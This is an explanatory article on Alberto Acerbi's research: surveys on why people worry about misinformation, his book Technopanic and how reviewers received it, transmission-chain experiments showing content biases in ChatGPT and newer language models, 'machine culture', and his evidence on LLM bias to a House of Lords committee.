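In 2022 Altay and Acerbi asked 300 people in the UK and 302 in the US how serious a problem misinformation was, and tested five possible reasons for their concern. The best predictor in both countries was the third-person effect, the belief that other people are more easily influenced by media than oneself. Its correlation with concern was 0.28 in the UK and 0.30 in the US. Dislike of new technology, a belief that the world is dangerous and a belief that social problems have simple causes were weaker predictors, with correlations of 0.17 or less.

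Participants who doubted the public's ability to spot misinformation were more concerned about it, but doubts about friends and family made no clear difference. 77% of participants thought that people in general were more vulnerable to misinformation than they were themselves.

In a second pair of surveys, with 300 people in the UK and 299 in the US, the more worried participants were more willing to like and share alarming headlines about misinformation. Altay and Acerbi conclude that such headlines spread partly because they appeal to people who already think others are gullible.

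The five factors together explained only about 10% of the differences in concern, and the samples did not represent either country's population. The evidence also does not establish the causal claim implied by "because" in the article's title, since people who worry about misinformation for other reasons may come to think that the public is falling for it.

Acerbi, Fattorini, Bucchi and Loner examined 238 speeches by European Commission presidents, vice-presidents and commissioners from 2016 to mid-2024. *Weapon and Poison* reports that the speakers described disinformation as a root cause of unwelcome events and citizens as easy to fool. They blamed hostile states, "bad actors" and digital platforms, and used metaphors of war and disease, with media literacy as the "vaccine". The researchers argue that this language favours top-down solutions over democratic dialogue. An analysis of speeches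 cannot show how large the threat was, and some of the blame may have been deserved.

### *Technopanic* and its reviewers

Acerbi brought these arguments together for a general audience in *Tecnopanico*, which il Mulino published in Italian in 2025. The English edition, Acerbi (2026), *Technopanic*, came out in May 2026. He uses "technopanic" to mean fear of a new communication technology that goes beyond the evidence of harm. His examples include Plato's worry that writing would make people forgetful and the 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*, which supposedly convinced huge numbers of Americans that Martians had landed. Later research found little sign of mass panic over the broadcast.

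Acerbi mainly argues in the book that many supposed effects of digital media are more likely to be symptoms of social problems than their causes. According to a review by Rubin (2025), he spends many pages on the difference between correlation and causation. If a man who dislikes immigration reads a newspaper hostile to immigrants, Acerbi thinks it more plausible that he chose the newspaper because of his views than that the newspaper gave him those views. He argues similarly that false beliefs succeed mostly because they fit what people already find intuitive. Social media make conspiracy theories easy to find, but it is harder to show that social media have made more people believe them.

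Rubin finds the book convincing overall but sometimes too categorical, including on the success of false beliefs. For example, readers may choose a newspaper that suits them and then become more hostile because of what they read, so evidence for one direction of causation does not rule out the other.

Rubin also sees an apparent contradiction in the book, which doubts the power of the media but blames traditional media for spreading technopanics. Altay and Acerbi had partly answered this two years earlier by arguing that the media and politicians probably feed existing fears and are unlikely to create them from nothing. That argument is at least consistent with Acerbi's view of misinformation, though it places less blame on traditional media.

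Rubin finds the chapter on remedies the weakest part of the book and considers it unrealistic to ask people to use social media thoughtfully and with common sense. Acerbi's other proposal, to increase trust in reliable sources, follows from the simulation, but he admits that this is difficult to do. Rubin adds that the book deals almost entirely with Western countries. This matters especially for the low estimates of misinformation, which Acerbi, Altay and Mercier warn may not hold in poorer parts of the world.

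Bizzotto (2026), who studies misinformation about mental health, welcomes the book's view of people as capable of judgement. But she notes that it treats misinformation mainly as general media content and leaves out deepfakes and misinformation tailored to particular groups, such as online health communities. A national average could hide this kind of harm. If members of a small forum for people with a serious illness recommend a useless treatment, the posts may matter a great deal to their readers while hardly affecting the country's overall figures. Bizzotto considers the omissions understandable in a short book.

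*Tecnopanico* also covers the fear that smartphones and social media harm young people's mental health. Rubin reports Acerbi's argument that researchers have not yet shown a direct link and disagree about how large the negative effects are. Phone use and unhappiness could be correlated because phones make teenagers unhappy, because unhappy teenagers use their phones more, or because something else, such as loneliness, causes both. Rubin recalls an earlier alarm over "Internet Addiction Disorder", for which public services opened treatment programmes although neither the American Psychiatric Association nor the World Health Organization ever recognised it. But disagreement among researchers does not show that phones are harmless, and politicians considering a ban for under-16s or under-18s may have to decide before the question is settled.

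## Work on large language models and public views on AI

In 2023 Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield gave ChatGPT a retelling task that researchers normally give to people. Journalists, advertisers and academics were starting to write with such systems, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield wanted to know which details a large language model keeps when it shortens a story.

### The ChatGPT experiments

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, reused texts from five earlier studies with human participants. They registered their predictions and methods in advance and used the version of ChatGPT from 9 January 2023. Their prompt asked for a shorter summary of the story and allowed the model to omit some information. They gave the first and second summaries back to ChatGPT with the same prompt, making a chain of three steps.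 They ran five chains for each experiment.

One of the researchers then checked which pieces of the original information each summary contained. In four of the five experiments, an independent coder who did not know the predictions also checked the summaries. ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as the people in the original studies.

| Favoured content | Compared with | Example of favoured content | Coefficient |
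|---|---|---|---|
| Fits gender stereotypes | Goes against them | A wife cooks for a dinner party | 0.058 |
| Negative | Positive | A girl on a flight sits near a man with a nasty cold | 0.117 |
| Social | Non-social | A student has an affair with a professor | 0.321 |
| Threat-related | Other negative or neutral | A shoe's strap can cause sprained ankles | 0.523 |
| Negative, social or biologically odd | Other content | The hairs of a character's chin become spiders | 0.076 |

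The coefficient is the average difference in the share of information that survived. For the flight story, 0.117 means that the share of negative details ChatGPT kept was about 12 percentage points higher than the share of positive ones. Each row comes from different material, so the table does not show that threats matter nine times as much as stereotypes.

The flight story also contained ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. ChatGPT mostly interpreted these details negatively, as people had.

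ChatGPT's preferences were "human-like" in that they pointed the same way as people's, but they differed in some details. People in the original study remembered gossip and ordinary social information about equally well, but ChatGPT kept more gossip than ordinary social information, which largely explains the high figure for social content. The gossip was mostly negative, which may have contributed to this difference. People also favoured details that went against gender stereotypes early in the chain and stereotypical ones only later, whereas ChatGPT favoured stereotypical details from the first summary.

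Most of the change happened in that first summary, and the next two steps altered little, so someone who asks for a single summary already gets most of the effect. Five runs of one model on one story, with two near-repeats in each run, show that ChatGPT treated that story consistently, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would treat other stories. Only the last two experiments used more than one text.

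Acerbi and Stubbersfield acknowledge that they tested one model with one prompt, and that small changes in wording can affect a model's output unpredictably. The result is best read as a finding about an early chatbot.

### Tests on newer models

Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected later models to show most of the same biases. They reasoned that developers try to remove gender stereotypes, but that few people would consider a preference for gossip or information about threats harmful. Later evidence only partly supports their prediction.

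In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues ran much longer chains, of 50 steps, with six models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama and Mistral. They started from 20 texts and told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At each step they measured how toxic (rude or disrespectful), positive, difficult and long the text was.

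They wanted to know whether the texts moved towards an attractor, a value that chains approach from different starting points. For each property they fitted a straight line,

final value = I + s × initial value,

where I and s are numbers estimated from the chains. The attractor lies at I/(1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. Suppose that positivity runs from −1 to 1, with I = 0.3 and s = 0.4. The attractor is then at 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 reaches 0.1 after 50 steps and 0.34 after another 50, while a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.66 and then to about 0.56.

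Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every model, task and property. Their criterion is easy to meet, since any slope between −1 and 1 counts, but the differences in strength are informative. Toxicity fell quickly to almost nothing. Attraction was strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. The two freer tasks also led to more positive texts, and with those tasks the texts often kept changing well after the first step. For instance, Mistral's texts were at first less toxic than those of the smaller Llama model, but after nine steps they were more toxic.

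This does not directly contradict the 2023 result, because Perez and colleagues measured the tone of whole texts, whereas Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted the details that survived. A summary can include every misfortune in a story and still have a polite, even tone.

A more recent model, however, seems to soften negative feeling. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through 100 steps of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, instructing it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. In one experiment they wrote five versions of a post about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each with a different emotion, and ran 100 chains from each. Another AI system then rated the results from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive).

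| Emotion in the original post | Tone at the start | Tone after 100 steps | Share still judged to express that emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 1.21 | 2.05 | 96% |
| Anger | 1.28 | 2.24 | 94% |
| Disgust | 1.01 | 4.09 | 4% |
| Joy | 7.00 | 6.81 | 89% |
| Hope | 7.00 | 6.75 | 32% |

All three negative posts moved towards neutral, and the positive ones hardly moved. In a final step, the model rewrote the text for a human reader. The share of anxious posts still judged anxious then dropped from 96% to 27%, and most of the others came across as hopeful. The judge had to choose one of the five emotions, with no option for "none", so some texts still judged angry or anxious may have become rather flat. Even so, a general preference for negative content would produce a drift in the opposite direction.

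Another of their experiments fits the older result better. When four arguments about a housing or free-speech dispute appeared in the same text, the two that people tend to find stronger kept an average of 25% of their content, compared with 14% for the two weaker ones. Arguments for and against the proposal were preserved about equally. When each argument appeared alone, the stronger ones had almost no advantage. Some content that appeals to people was therefore still preserved better by a newer model, at least when it had to share space with other arguments.

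Neither study reran the five ChatGPT experiments, which put good and bad events in the same story. It is unclear whether current models would still retain a bad detail, such as the man with the cold, over a good one, such as the upgrade to business class.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tracked 26 pieces of information in a short news article. About nine survived a hundred relays, which is an extreme case, but most of the loss came in the first twenty. Hedges and claims attributed to people were among the first lost. People who read texts from the ends of such chains found them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts. The loss of hedges and attributions may matter more than negativity for Acerbi's picture of people as wary learners, because readers can hardly be wary of a claim if the summary has removed the signs that it was uncertain or disputed.

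Language models also change a text when they summarise it only once, which is how most people use them. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that models changed the sentiment of the source in 21.86% of cases on average. That figure counts changes of tone, so it is not evidence of a preference for bad news.

Stereotypes also persist, though the results depend on the model and the measure. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychologists rated three small open models' summaries of people's life stories and found the most gender stereotypes in Qwen-7B's. In *HALF* (2025), which also covers larger models, Claude 4 had the lowest score for stereotyped wording (0.012) but the highest for adding personal details, such as gender, that the source did not support (0.500).

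### What a model's preferences reveal about culture

People may have evolved to attend to gossip and danger because doing so benefited them. LLMs have no such history, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that they reproduce a similar bias from their training data. In this account, people have long preferred to write down and repeat certain kinds of content, which is therefore common in the books and web pages used for training.

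Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) go further in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, arguing that the ChatGPT result suggests that content biases found in the laboratory also operate in real-world culture. Alex Mesoudi, Acerbi's frequent co-author, was one of the four researchers.

The inference works only if a model's output reflects its training text fairly directly. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after fine-tuning, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and behave acceptably. Fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the pull towards non-toxic text and weaken the pull on the text's difficulty. If a company trains its model to be pleasant, the model's mild summaries are weak evidence of what people like to read. Acerbi and Stubbersfield themselves warned that the value of LLMs for studying culture would depend on how other processes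 constrain the output.

Acerbi has continued this line of work with a newer study, which he described in November 2026. It uses transmission chains to estimate how fast and how far culture changes in populations of AI agents. Like the voter-fraud study, it relies on approximate Bayesian computation, which fits a simulation to data by trying many settings. He also mentioned a position paper that presents cultural evolution as a promising framework for studying AI systems.

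### Machine culture

In 2023, Acerbi and fourteen co-authors published an article on "machine culture", meaning culture that machines generate or help to pass on. They argue that intelligent machines will transform variation, transmission and selection, the three ingredients of any evolutionary process.

Machines can add to variation, the supply of new things to copy. Programs that learn by practice have found unfamiliar ways of playing the board game Go, which human players can adopt. Transmission changes when someone learns how to prune a rose from a chatbot instead of from a neighbour or a book. Social media algorithms affect selection by ranking posts, which influences what people see and might pass on. By that measure, machines were shaping culture long before ChatGPT. In the 2023 experiments, ChatGPT took part in both transmission and selection, since it passed on a story but kept only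 some parts of it.

The article predicts a transformation, while *Technopanic* warns readers against exaggerating the power of new media. They can both be right, because a machine can change which songs, moves or phrases are in circulation without making people more gullible. Some evidence suggests that the influence also reaches people offline. A 2024 study by Yakura and colleagues, listed on the website of a related research project, *Machine Culture*, reports that LLMs influence how people speak.

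### Bias, regulation and the evidence to the Lords

Acerbi has explained publicly that "bias" is not an accusation. In an interview with Dolan (2023) for *OpenAI's ChatGPT exhibits a surprisingly human-like transmission chain bias*, he imagined an LLM that gives him daily advice about climbing. He would want it to emphasize a forecast storm, but would not want the same emphasis on threats in a news summary. He advised people to remember that ChatGPT's answers and summaries "are not neutral".

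In September 2023, he and Stubbersfield made a similar argument in *Human-like content biases in Large Language Models*, their written evidence to a House of Lords committee inquiry into LLMs. They noted that the British government's white paper on AI mentioned prejudice about gender and race but not subtler preferences for negative or threatening content. They wrote that these preferences could make people more negative, lead them to overestimate threats, and contribute to the role of LLMs in spreading misinformation. They asked regulators to understand such biases when deciding how to detect and monitor bias, but did not propose a specific rule.

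The last part of the warning, in the evidence to the Lords, is only that LLMs "could" make misinformation worse. This is in tension with Acerbi's argument in *Misinformation on Misinformation*, from the same year, that people overestimate the problem. It does not strictly contradict that argument, since a problem can be smaller than people think and still grow.

But the argument has gaps, because the experiments showed that ChatGPT favoured negative and threatening details but did not test whether people who read such summaries become more fearful, or whether false stories then spread further. Acerbi's studies of online sharing found an advantage for negative content but not for threats, so they give only limited support for these untested steps. Also, a summary that emphasises bad news is not misinformation if the news is accurate.

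The journal article is more careful, adding that an LLM summarising research for a newspaper would not necessarily favour such content more than a human editor does. The evidence to the Lords leaves out this comparison, although Acerbi and his co-authors have criticised others for quoting alarming figures about misinformation without a comparison. The later findings on Gemini weaken the warning further, at least for models that tone down negative emotion.

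### Generative AI in *Technopanic*

Reviewers give different impressions of how well the book deals with generative AI. A university librarian in Rome credits it with a sound framework for thinking about the subject, although Acerbi wrote it while the technology was changing quickly. The librarian says the book recommends digital literacy over prohibition. Bizzotto (2026) notes that it does not cover deepfakes, which are among the most obvious uses of generative AI to mislead. The librarian mentions deepfakes, but only as an extension of Acerbi's distinction between ordinary online behaviour and illegal acts such as cyberbullying. Both reviewers could be right if the book offers general principles but little about particular uses of AI.

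The journal article, the Lords evidence and the interview with Dolan are all about how AI affects information and culture. Acerbi takes no position in them on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Can AI persuade people?

One argument in *Technopanic* also matters for AI. Bizzotto reports Acerbi's view that persuasion, especially online, is much harder than people assume. One of his examples is Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook data improperly to target political messages. Many people thought this had decided the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum (Rubin, 2025). Acerbi accepts that the company misused the data but sees no evidence that it swung either vote.

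Unlike a targeted advertisement, an LLM can answer objections. Experiments have found that conversations with LLMs can shift people's opinions, so doubts about whether targeted advertising works do not automatically apply to chatbots.

Such shifts are compatible with Acerbi's theory, in which wary learners listen to good reasons, since a long exchange gives them more reasons than a slogan does. But a convincing argument can be wrong, and wariness protects people only to the extent that they can tell when a chatbot's reasons are bad.
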